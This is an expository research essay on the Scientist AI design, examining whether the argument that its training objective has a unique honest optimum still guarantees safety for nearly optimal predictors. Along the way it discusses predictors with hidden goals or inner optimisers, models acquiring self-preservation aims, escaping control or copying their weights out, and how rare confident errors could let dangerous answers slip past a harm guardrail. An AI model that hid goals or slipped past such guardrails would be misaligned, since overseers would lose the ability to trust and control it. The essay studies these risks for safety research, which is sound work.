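# Whether inductive-bias arguments can replace uniqueness-of-optimum arguments for goal-free predictors

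## What is the argument from a unique optimum?

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence that answers questions about the world and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Companies now build language models by training a network to continue human-written text, then training it further to produce outputs that people or automatic graders score highly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that either stage can leave a system with aims nobody chose, such as self-preservation, and that a very capable system with such aims could escape human control. They want to build something closer to a theoretical scientist instead, which explains data and reports how probable things are.

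Whether such a system would lack goals depends on what its training produces. One safety argument is that the training objective has a single best solution and that this solution is an honest predictor, so a system that reaches it cannot have a hidden agenda. Real training stops short of the best solution, so the case for safety then has to rest on which of many imperfect systems training tends to produce. The first argument is much easier to state, and it is hard to fault for a system that does reach the best solution.

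### Predictors, loss and the posterior

A *predictor* here is a trained neural network that takes a question of the form "given x, how likely is it that y is true?" and returns a probability. Its answers depend on its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that start at random values. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the *loss*, which measures how far the predictor's answers are from the target. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it slightly in that direction.

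The training data and loss often don't determine what the trained network will do. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, so a fitting method that returns the smoothest one does so because of how the method works. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

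The target of a Scientist AI predictor is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities obtained by updating a starting *prior* on the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the prior gives these theories 80 and 20 percent. The coin lands heads twice. A fair coin does that a quarter of the time and a two-headed coin always does, so the theories now have weights of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which makes them equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average over both theories, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Scientist AI applies the same rule to theories about the whole world, with a prior that favours short descriptions. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

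*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of the design. An automated step first rewrites ordinary text as records of who claimed what. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain source made that claim on a certain date. Only measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. The predictor is then trained toward the posterior given this fixed dataset. The effects of its answers never feed back into the training run, a restriction called consequence-invariance. Before an answer reaches users, a filter called the *guardrail* uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

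### Why a good score has one best answer

We can teach a network about the coin by simulation. We pick one of the two theories at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, toss the imaginary coin it describes, and score the network's answer against the result. Heads comes up in 75 percent of these tosses. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training the question-answering part of Scientist AI largely on simulated data of this kind, drawn from the system's own theories, which is why they expect computing power rather than data to limit its accuracy.

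The standard score is the *log loss*. If the network gave heads the probability $q$, its loss is $-\ln q$ when the coin lands heads and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it lands tails. Write $p$ for the true share of heads. The expected loss is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and adding and subtracting the loss at $q=p$ splits it into two parts:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{a constant}}+\underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

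The constant, called the entropy, depends only on the coin. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, is the extra expected loss from answering $q$ when the true probability is $p$. Its slope in $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it. The divergence therefore falls to zero at $q=p$ and rises on both sides, so $q=p$ is the only answer that minimizes it.

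The table below gives the numbers for the coin with $p = 0.75$. Its last column shows a different score, the absolute gap between the answer and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

| Answer $q$ | Expected log loss | Excess over the minimum (KL) | Expected absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6931 | 0.1308 | 0.500 |
| 0.74 | 0.5626 | 0.0003 | 0.380 |
| 0.75 | 0.5623 | 0 | 0.375 |
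| 0.90 | 0.6547 | 0.0923 | 0.300 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 0.250 |

A predictor minimizes its expected log loss by reporting the true probability. If it is scored on the absolute gap between its answer and the outcome, it does best by claiming certainty in the likelier outcome, even when that outcome is uncertain. For a fair coin, the expected absolute gap is 0.5 whatever the answer, so a network trained on that score could give any number from 0 to 1 without penalty. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if the true probability is its only best answer, and log loss is the best-known example.

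A unique optimum does not guarantee an honest predictor. Doubling the loss on every toss that lands heads still leaves a single best answer, but moves it to $2p/(1+p)$, or about 0.86 for this coin. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave a classifier with double weight on one class as their example of a classifier with a preference. The safety argument needs an objective whose only best solution is the posterior.

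### The argument

Bengio and colleagues write that condition into the 2026 design as Requirement 3.34. The training objective $J$ must be zero at the posterior $P_n$, for a dataset of $n$ records, and positive for every other predictor. In theory, this is easy to satisfy with the KL divergence between posterior and predictor on each question, averaged over all questions with some weight on every one. Since no divergence can be negative, the average is zero only if every divergence is zero. In practice, nobody can compute the posterior, since that would mean summing over every possible theory. The 2025 paper points instead to methods such as GFlowNets, which train a network to match a distribution known only up to a scaling factor. The posterior over theories is such a distribution because it is proportional to prior times likelihood. When the loss on one of these objectives is exactly zero,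 the network's probabilities equal the posterior's.

With the requirement in place, the argument runs:

1. The objective has one minimiser, the posterior.
2. The posterior has no stake in outcomes. The prior and the data fix each of its probabilities, and what people will do with an answer never enters as something to prefer or avoid.
3. A predictor that reaches the minimum gives the posterior's probability on every question.
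4. To pursue a hidden goal through its answers, a predictor would have to shift at least one of them, and any shift lifts the loss above the minimum. So a predictor at the minimum has no freedom left to use.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that the posterior has no preference about outcomes. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to a simulator of the laws of physics, which would forecast a disaster the same way it forecasts a harvest. Bengio and colleagues support the claim with a short proof that if the prior and the past do not distinguish two futures, swapping their labels leaves the posterior's answers unchanged. A predictor that favored one of the two futures would break this symmetry. The 2025 paper defines a goal-directed agent as one with such a preference, all else being equal.

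This makes the step nearly true by definition, which strengthens it but also limits what it shows, because neutrality here is relative to the prior. If someone had built the prior or selected the data so that honest conditioning on them steered events toward some outcome, the posterior would pass the symmetry test and still steer events. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral construction and place the engineered case outside their scope. Honesty is also relative to the prior. In the coin example, the honest answer is 0.75, although the coin's real chance of heads is either one half or one.

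A "goal" here means one that shows in the predictor's answers, and uniqueness also applies to the answers rather than the weights. Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as a function from questions to probabilities, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units inside a network along with their connections changes the weights but none of the answers. The argument therefore doesn't settle what happens inside the network. One network at the optimum might contain only a compact model of the world, while another that gives the same answers might contain an *inner optimiser*, a learned process that searches for ways to reach a goal. The predictor also has no memory between questions by design, so the network with the inner optimiser would have no opportunity to act differently. It would be harmless as long as it stayed exactly at the optimum, but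 only on the questions that the objective covers.

### Two places where the optimum is not unique

Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that the argument depends on each question having one valid answer, and they looked for exceptions. One is a contradictory question. The probability of y given x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x, so if x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the objective, just as any answer satisfied the absolute gap for a fair coin, and a hidden process could use that freedom to influence its readers. The remedy is to exclude contradictory questions, but spotting a contradiction in a long context can take a lot of computation.

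Self-fulfilling forecasts are the other exception. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of an election in which voters trust the system enough to back whichever candidate it names, so a forecast for either candidate would come true. The 2026 design avoids this problem by asking how likely a candidate is to win given that the system releases the number q. Each possible announcement has one posterior probability, so the predictor's target is unique again. Somebody still has to choose which self-consistent forecast to publish, but that choice moves to the code around the predictor, where explicit, audited rules are supposed to govern it.

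### The limit result

An honest predictor could still do harm by answering dangerous questions truthfully, which is the reason for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues combine the two in a short appendix. Fix a harm $H$, and let $a_H(Q)$ be the amount by which deploying predictor $Q$ behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm), compared with a system that never answers. The posterior supplies these probabilities. Let $A_{\text{safe}}$ be the largest increase the designers will accept. If the predictor $Q_t$ approaches the posterior as training time $t$ grows, its guarded behaviour approaches that of the guarded posterior, and

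$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

The inequality at the end is an extra assumption that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail's rule does not imply this, because it checks answers one at a time. Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million if the system stays silent, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, against a threshold of 0.02. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the probability of harm to roughly 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that designers must check or assume the condition for each harm and each deployment.

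The argument also assumes convergence, meaning that the share of deployment questions with a noticeable error shrinks to zero as training continues. Errors can still persist on ever rarer questions, so the limit result also requires that the harm in question not arise through errors on those questions. The limit is taken in computing power with the data held fixed, so more training brings the predictor closer to a posterior that may itself be wrong about a hazard that barely appears in the data.

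### From main promise to fallback

The argument's role in the programme has changed over about eighteen months. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented it as an advantage of Scientist AI. They wrote that the training objective has a single optimal solution and that more computing power makes training more likely to get close to it, so Scientist AI would become safer with scale, while ordinary systems seemed to become more deceptive. They added that finite computing power leaves room for unexpected behaviour, which they proposed to handle with confidence intervals and guardrails.

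By October 2025, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), a set of lecture slides, listed two separate points. Updates that ignore the effects of predictions on the world give "no advantage for agentic solutions", and a global minimum without agency gives a "disadvantage for agentic solutions". Only the second point is the uniqueness argument. It goes further than the end-point version because it suggests that a predictor with goals has higher loss even before training ends. A small, well-placed deviation may add very little loss, though. In the table above, moving the answer from 0.75 to 0.74 adds 0.0003.

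*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview that LawZero published in March, describes a starting point without agency (a random network) and an end point without agency (the disinterested scientist), and locates the difficulty between them. A month later, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio still introduced the predictor by its objective, which is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor", and said that this objective penalises the large deviations a harmful plan would need. But he based the guarantee on how unlikely training from a random network is to arrive at such a plan.

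In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues offer the limit result as a fallback for readers who do not accept the assumptions behind the main theorem. That theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor at every step of training. They wanted such a bound because training might pass through dangerous predictors with a loss above zero before it reaches the posterior, if it ever does.

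## Why does the argument fail for a predictor that is only nearly optimal?

Real training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the resulting predictor can still make errors. The *near-optimal set* contains every predictor whose loss is within a small gap, δ, of the lowest possible. Some of these predictors are slightly off on every question, while others match the posterior almost everywhere but are badly wrong on a handful of questions. Both kinds can have the same loss, so knowing the loss isn't enough to tell which kind training has produced. Safety depends on how many wrong answers a small gap permits, and which ones.

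### What a small gap guarantees

Take one yes/no question, with posterior probability $p$ and predicted probability $q$. *Pinsker's inequality* puts a floor under the extra loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge 2(p-q)^2.$$

To see why, let $f(q)$ be the left side minus the right side. It is zero at $q=p$, and its slope is

$$f'(q) = (q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right).$$

Since $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 1/4, the bracket is never negative. The function therefore falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero.

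If the training objective is the average KL divergence, the gap δ is the average of these penalties over the training questions. Suppose a share $s$ of the questions have answers that are off by $\eta$ or more. Those questions alone add at least $2\eta^2 s$ to the average, so

$$s \le \frac{\delta}{2\eta^2}.$$

The table shows this limit for three gaps, measured in nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural).

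| Loss gap δ | Largest share off by 0.1 or more | Largest share off by 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.56% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.056% |

The same inequality caps the average error at $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which is about 0.07 for a gap of 0.01. A forecaster that good would be useful for most purposes. But even the smallest gap in the table allows 556 answers in every million to be off by 0.3.

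A predictor can also come close to the limit. One that is exact on all but 5.4 percent of questions, and answers 0.65 on those when the posterior is 0.35, has a gap of 0.01. The calculation doesn't determine which questions make up the 5.4 percent. They could be scattered over every subject or include every question about one hazard.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident errors. They call a predictor *epistemically cautious* if it rarely claims a confidence that the posterior lacks. At their level of 0.1, for example, an answer fails if it is below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.1, or above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.9. Each failure adds at least about 0.021 nats to the expected loss on that question, so a predictor with an average loss gap of 0.01 nats could fail on up to 48 percent of questions. The gap has to be much smaller than 0.01 to usefully limit errors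 in answers near zero, where a guardrail's estimates of harm mostly lie.

### The price of a rare false "safe"

Suppose the posterior puts the chance of some harm at 1 percent if the system stays silent and 50 percent if it releases a certain answer. The guardrail should register a jump of about 4.6 in the log-odds of harm and block the release. A predictor that gives 1 percent in both cases registers no jump, and the answer goes out. The error costs

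$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

on that question. That is a heavy penalty, about 12 times the cost of calling the 75-percent coin fair. But if the question makes up one in a million of those that training asks, the error adds only 0.0000016 to the average loss. A predictor that answered 0.74 instead of 0.75 on every coin question would have a gap more than 100 times larger. Ranking predictors by loss would put the dangerous one ahead of the slightly careless one.

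The penalty for such an error is even smaller at lower probabilities. Suppose releasing an answer raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the predictor reports one in a million in both cases. Its estimate for the case where the answer is released is too low by a factor of 1,000, so the guardrail misses a log-odds increase of 6.9. The penalty on that question, before any averaging, is 0.006 nats.

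Bengio's point that the objective penalises large deviations therefore depends on how often the questions where they occur come up in training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge something like 100 risky turns with each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If each of these 10,000 questions made up a millionth of training, misjudging them all at 1.6 nats apiece would add 0.016 to the loss, which might well be noticeable. If all 10,000 together made up a millionth, the increase would again be 0.0000016. Bengio and colleagues expect broad deviations to raise a predictor's loss noticeably, but accept that more localised ones can leave it almost unchanged. They would also give safety questions extra weight in training, which helps to the extent that the designers can identify those questions in advance.

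### From the formula to a real training run

So far the calculation has assumed that users ask the same questions as in training, in the same proportions. If they can ask some questions up to 20 times as often, the limit on bad answers rises by the same factor, from 5.6 percent to 111 percent, which is no limit. Training also samples almost none of the possible questions, because a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms. Uniqueness requires a loss that responds to an error on any possible question. In practice, the network's answers to unsampled questions depend on how it generalises from the sampled ones.

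*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard epidemic model to show how much a good fit can leave undetermined. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days. Both fit the early weeks equally well, but the first predicts a peak with about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second a peak with about 1.5 percent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the starting guess determined the forecast. They call this *underspecification*,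 meaning that the data and loss don't determine which of several differently behaving solutions training returns.

Another problem is that nobody can compute the posterior, the predictor's target. Bengio and colleagues mean that a predictor approaches it up to an error that depends on the computing budget, and they leave the size of that error to future work. In their design, a second trained model, the Explainer, generates a few statements that might account for the facts in a question, and the predictor can average over those instead of over every possible theory. That average omits any theory the Explainer never generates, however probable it is. Methods such as GFlowNets avoid the full sum by checking the network's probabilities against one another in small steps, but small errors can compound across those steps. If 100 steps in a chain are each 1 percent too high, the final probability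 is too high by a factor of 2.7.

Researchers also cannot measure the gap directly, because a network's loss on real outcomes is the gap plus the entropy, and only the sum is visible. A measured loss of about 0.65 could come from a perfect answer about a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, or from answering 0.90 for the 75-percent coin. The Scientist AI objective is zero at the posterior, so its value would be the gap, but evaluating it exactly requires the posterior itself. GFlowNet-style losses are a partial exception, since their minimum is known to be zero and researchers can compute the loss on the checks they sample. They still need a way to convert that loss into errors on answers.

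Limited computing power also makes an honest predictor look worse than it is. For example, the axioms determine whether a particular digit of π, far beyond any yet calculated, is a 7, so the ideal posterior for that claim is 0 or 1. A sensible network answers 0.1, and over many such claims its average loss is 0.33 nats higher than the ideal predictor's. If more than about 3 percent of training questions were like this, the honest network could not get its average loss within 0.01 nats of the ideal. A gap that large might also hide rare false "safe" answers, because they would add very little to the total loss.

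Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, and they compare this to an established theory failing in a regime that nobody had tested. They propose widening the safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is high. This is sensible when the size of the errors is roughly known. It helps less when the predictor is confidently wrong, because its stated uncertainty is then low. Setting the margin also requires an estimate of the approximation error, which nobody has yet.

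### Same score, different behaviour

The arithmetic shows which predictors could be in the near-optimal set. To find out which ones training produces, researchers can train the same network many times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that sets chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began from the same pretrained weights, and only the starting values of the small output layer and the order of the training examples varied. On ordinary test sentences the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two of them gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time.

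McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. In the ordinary training data, a sentence made of the same words as another usually follows from it, so a network can score well by checking for shared words. The shortcut fails on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with an average of 19. On another type, in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, it ranged from 4 to 76 percent. The ordinary scores barely distinguished copies that had picked up some grammar from copies that only matched words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study of the same 100 copies, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the better and worse generalisers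 sat in separate basins of the loss, with a region of higher loss between them.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise on systems much closer to practical use. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, which averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of a collection of images with unusual settings. A larger classifier, first trained on far more images, did better, but its copies still disagreed on 6 percent of the ordinary images and 25 percent of the unusual ones.

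D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how closely each model's judgments about occupations followed the share of women in those occupations. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's ordinary test score did little to predict where in that range it fell.

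The copies in these experiments had nearly equal scores, but they were not close to an ideal posterior. If two predictors both had a gap of 0.01, their answers to training questions could differ by at most about 0.14 on average. A classifier that gets a quarter of its images wrong may have a much larger gap. The results also concern accuracy on unusual inputs, where the loss gives no guarantee. So the experiments show that predictors with nearly equal scores can have large, systematic differences in behaviour, but not how much of the difference would remain if the loss were much closer to its minimum.

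### Does the variation shrink in language models?

More recent work on language models is somewhat more reassuring, at least for common cases. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the token-by-token KL divergence during training between models that differed only in seed. The models started out alike, since all gave nearly uniform predictions. They then converged sharply and moved apart sharply. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also faster and more reliable on frequent words than on infrequent ones, as one would expect from the loss arithmetic.

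*PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 new training runs of a family of small language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went similarly in all but a few runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the finished 410-million-weight models and found two whose predictions differed clearly from the others'. Both had sudden spikes in loss during training, so they were easy to spot from the ordinary training record. A rare false "safe" would not show up there.

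Behaviour on narrower sets of inputs varies more. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 models the same safety training and found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models that shared only the data and had different pretraining seeds.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of networks that includes standard language models. Each network turns an input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and scores each possible answer by how well the answer's own list matches. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition their representations are the same up to a linear transformation. The last layer's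 representation is therefore essentially unique at an exact optimum.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this fails once the match is only approximate. They built pairs of networks that agreed on the likeliest answer but differed in how they arranged the unlikely ones. By lengthening the vectors that represent the answers, they shrank the probabilities of the unlikely answers towards zero in both networks. The KL divergence between the two networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the measured difference between their representations stayed above 0.999, where zero would mean equivalent.

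They also found a similar case in ordinary training, where two image classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats from each other. One classifier's representation placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other's placed them between cars and horses. Because the two classifiers' answers were not close, this case shows that models with nearly equal losses can have learned different solutions. The stronger claim about models with nearly identical answers rests on the proof and the constructed pairs. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar answers and representations, which fits the finding that larger language models agree more across seeds.

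A predictor can have a different representation without having a hidden goal, and the theorem covers only the final layer. But the theorem relies on a property of KL divergence that matters for a guardrail, which is that it barely changes when a tiny probability is wrong by a large factor. This is why reporting one in a million instead of one in a thousand added only 0.006 nats to the loss. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that a distance based on logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, does limit how different two representations can be. KL divergence also gives a limit if no probability falls below a fixed floor. A guardrail that works in log-odds is sensitive to errors that barely change the usual training loss.

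### How ordinary errors compare with a hidden goal's

None of these experiments tested for goals. A predictor pursuing a goal would have to underestimate harm on questions where an accurate answer would get in its way, and stay accurate elsewhere so that people keep using it. The BERT copies made much cruder errors. A copy that relied on shared words gave the same wrong verdict wherever the words matched, regardless of the consequences, and a few dozen test sentences were enough to reveal this.

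Still, each copy's errors were correlated, because a single learned rule decided many answers at once. If each copy had made mistakes independently from one sentence to the next, at a common rate, accuracy on a large set of swapped sentences would have barely differed between copies. Instead, it ranged from 0 to 66 percent. This weakens any argument that counts how many separate mistakes a disaster would take. In the mental-health example, the guardrail has to pass 10,000 dangerous chatbot turns. A guardrail without any goal could pass most of them through one mistake, such as having learned to treat calmly worded messages as harmless.

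Bengio and colleagues exclude "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" from their safety claim, but mistakes caused by a shared shortcut are coordinated even without intent. Their definition of a dangerous predictor depends only on how much harm its guarded use adds, and they accept that a systematic misreading aligned with the harm would count as dangerous. They expect such cases to be rare among predictors with similar loss. The BERT results give some reason to doubt this, at least for harms that a simple shortcut could cause.

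For harms that need careful steering, the comparison is less worrying in that the seeds in these experiments produced simple rules and nothing resembling a plan that adapts to each user. It is more worrying in that errors confined to the few questions that matter would barely raise the loss and would be much harder to find than a crude rule. A crude rule affects many questions, so it tends to raise the loss or show up in testing once someone includes the right examples.

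McCoy and colleagues suggested making the copies behave more alike by using training data that covered more kinds of sentence, or networks with stronger inductive biases. Stronger biases would help safety only if they favour the right solution. The copies already agreed almost perfectly on one type of sentence. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly all wrongly concluded that the senators helped the managers, and none of the 100 scored above 4 percent on sentences of this type.

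## How can a claim about training outcomes become a safety bound?

A predictor can be dangerous even when its loss is close to optimal, so a safety case for a real training run has to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues show that this probability is at most the share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with similar loss, multiplied by a factor for how much training can raise that share. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the bound is useful only if the product is small, which they argue but do not prove.

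Bengio argued informally in a talk that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, so training is unlikely to reach one by accident.

### Which predictors count as dangerous

The designers first describe a harm $H$ in words, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. The risk of a predictor $Q$ is the quantity $a_H(Q)$ from the limit result, the rise in the log-odds of $H$ compared with a system that never answers. With $\gamma_Q$ for $Q$ behind its guardrail and "logit" for log-odds, it is

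$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \mathrm{do}(\gamma_Q))-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{silence}))\Big]_+$$

The "do" means that somebody installs the system rather than learns that it is there, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. $Q$ is a *dangerous predictor* if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds the limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. Under a limit of 0.7, the system can roughly double the odds of harm. If the chance of harm is one in a million with silence and five in a million with $Q$, then $a_H(Q)$ is $\ln 5$, about 1.6, so $Q$ is dangerous under that limit.

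This definition uses the posterior's probabilities, so it doesn't count a harm to which the posterior gives too little probability. If the guarded posterior exceeds $A_{\text{safe}}$, most predictors very close to it probably do too, so low-loss predictors would tend to be dangerous. Like the limit result, the new bound therefore has to assume that the guarded posterior is safe.

### Why the comparison goes band by band

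Random starting weights produce a distribution over predictors, written $\mu$, which becomes $\nu_t$ after $t$ training steps. Few predictors under $\mu$ should be dangerous because, as Fornasiere and colleagues argue, a persistent goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which random weights are unlikely to produce. But untrained networks are also incompetent, and training makes them more competent. If competent predictors are dangerous more often than incompetent ones, the share of dangerous predictors under $\mu$ underestimates the share among competent ones.

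In an invented case with two levels of loss, 9,999 of every 10,000 untrained networks have a high loss, and one in a million of those is dangerous. The remaining network has a low loss, and one in 10,000 low-loss networks is dangerous. Overall, about one untrained network in a million is dangerous. If training moves every network to the low loss without favouring any low-loss network over another, one in 10,000 trained networks is dangerous. That is about 100 times the original share, although training only lowered the loss.

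Bengio and colleagues avoid this by cutting the range of possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width. A *loss band* $B$ is the set of all predictors whose loss falls in one interval. Write $\mathcal A$ for the set of dangerous predictors. The *sparsity* of danger is the largest dangerous share in any band before training:

$$R_{\text{shell}}=\max_B\ \mu(\mathcal A\mid B).$$

In the invented case it is one in 10,000. The other number, $C_{\text{bad}}$, limits *enrichment*, the factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band. It has to satisfy

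$$\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\;\mu(\mathcal A\mid B)$$

for every training step and every band that training reaches. A further condition is that training never produces a kind of predictor that had zero probability at the start. Without it, the right-hand side could be undefined, or zero while the left was positive.

### The proof

Theorem 5.26 in the July 2026 paper is $\nu_t(\mathcal A)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. The proof starts by sorting trained predictors by band:

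$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)=\sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B).$$

This is the ordinary rule for averages. The overall dangerous share is the dangerous share in each band, weighted by how many trained predictors land there. The enrichment condition replaces each trained share with a multiple of the untrained one:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)\le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,\mu(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B).$$

No untrained share is larger than $R_{\text{shell}}$, so

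$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B \nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The last step holds because every trained predictor lies in exactly one band, so the weights add up to 1. Since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the worst case over all bands, the bound holds however far training has lowered the loss. In the invented example, if training can multiply the dangerous share in any band by at most 5, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 5 in 10,000.

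The bound applies to one training step and one harm at a time, so a designer who names 1,000 harms has to add up 1,000 bounds.

The proof uses no facts about neural networks, honesty or Bayesian posteriors, so it would also apply to a chatbot trained to maximise sales, but with a much larger $C_{\text{bad}}$.

### How much the theorem settles

Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the enrichment condition is granted. The condition asks only that some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exist, and one nearly always does. The proof still works if the dangerous share in each trained band is merely at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. Since no share can exceed 1, the choice $C_{\text{bad}}=1/R_{\text{shell}}$ always satisfies this, and the bound becomes

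$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)\le \frac{1}{R_{\text{shell}}}\,R_{\text{shell}}=1,$$

which is true of any probability. The condition as they write it is slightly stricter, because it compares each band with its own untrained share. A constant that always works there is 1 divided by the smallest nonzero share in any band, provided the number of bands is finite. The product is then 1 or more. So even a training method that produced a dangerous predictor every time could satisfy the condition, and everything depends on the size of $C_{\text{bad}}$.

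The product can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose that in one band, one predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training and one in a million is dangerous after. That result would be tolerable, but it raises $C_{\text{bad}}$ to a million. If another band has a starting share of one in 10,000, the product is 100, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A useful bound needs either a small enrichment factor in every band or a separate calculation for each band, which an appendix to the paper attempts.

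That paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" for statements that follow from the definitions, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for informal ones. It gives the reasons for expecting $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small in remarks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small in any specific scenario and that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, but they propose experiments that could refute a claimed value. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". It also says the chance of a dangerous predictor is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", which is accurate only if those conditions include the product being small.

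### Training without feedback from consequences

Something would have to make training favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss, and the most obvious candidate is a reward for results. For example, a developer might keep whichever version of a forecaster proved more accurate after release. One version predicts that a bank will probably fail, depositors read this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. That version scores well, and repeated selection would favour forecasts that make themselves come true.

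*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to exclude this. Informally, it requires that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice of which saved version to keep favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects are observed, predicted or only desired. Fornasiere and colleagues note that the condition also excludes objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance.

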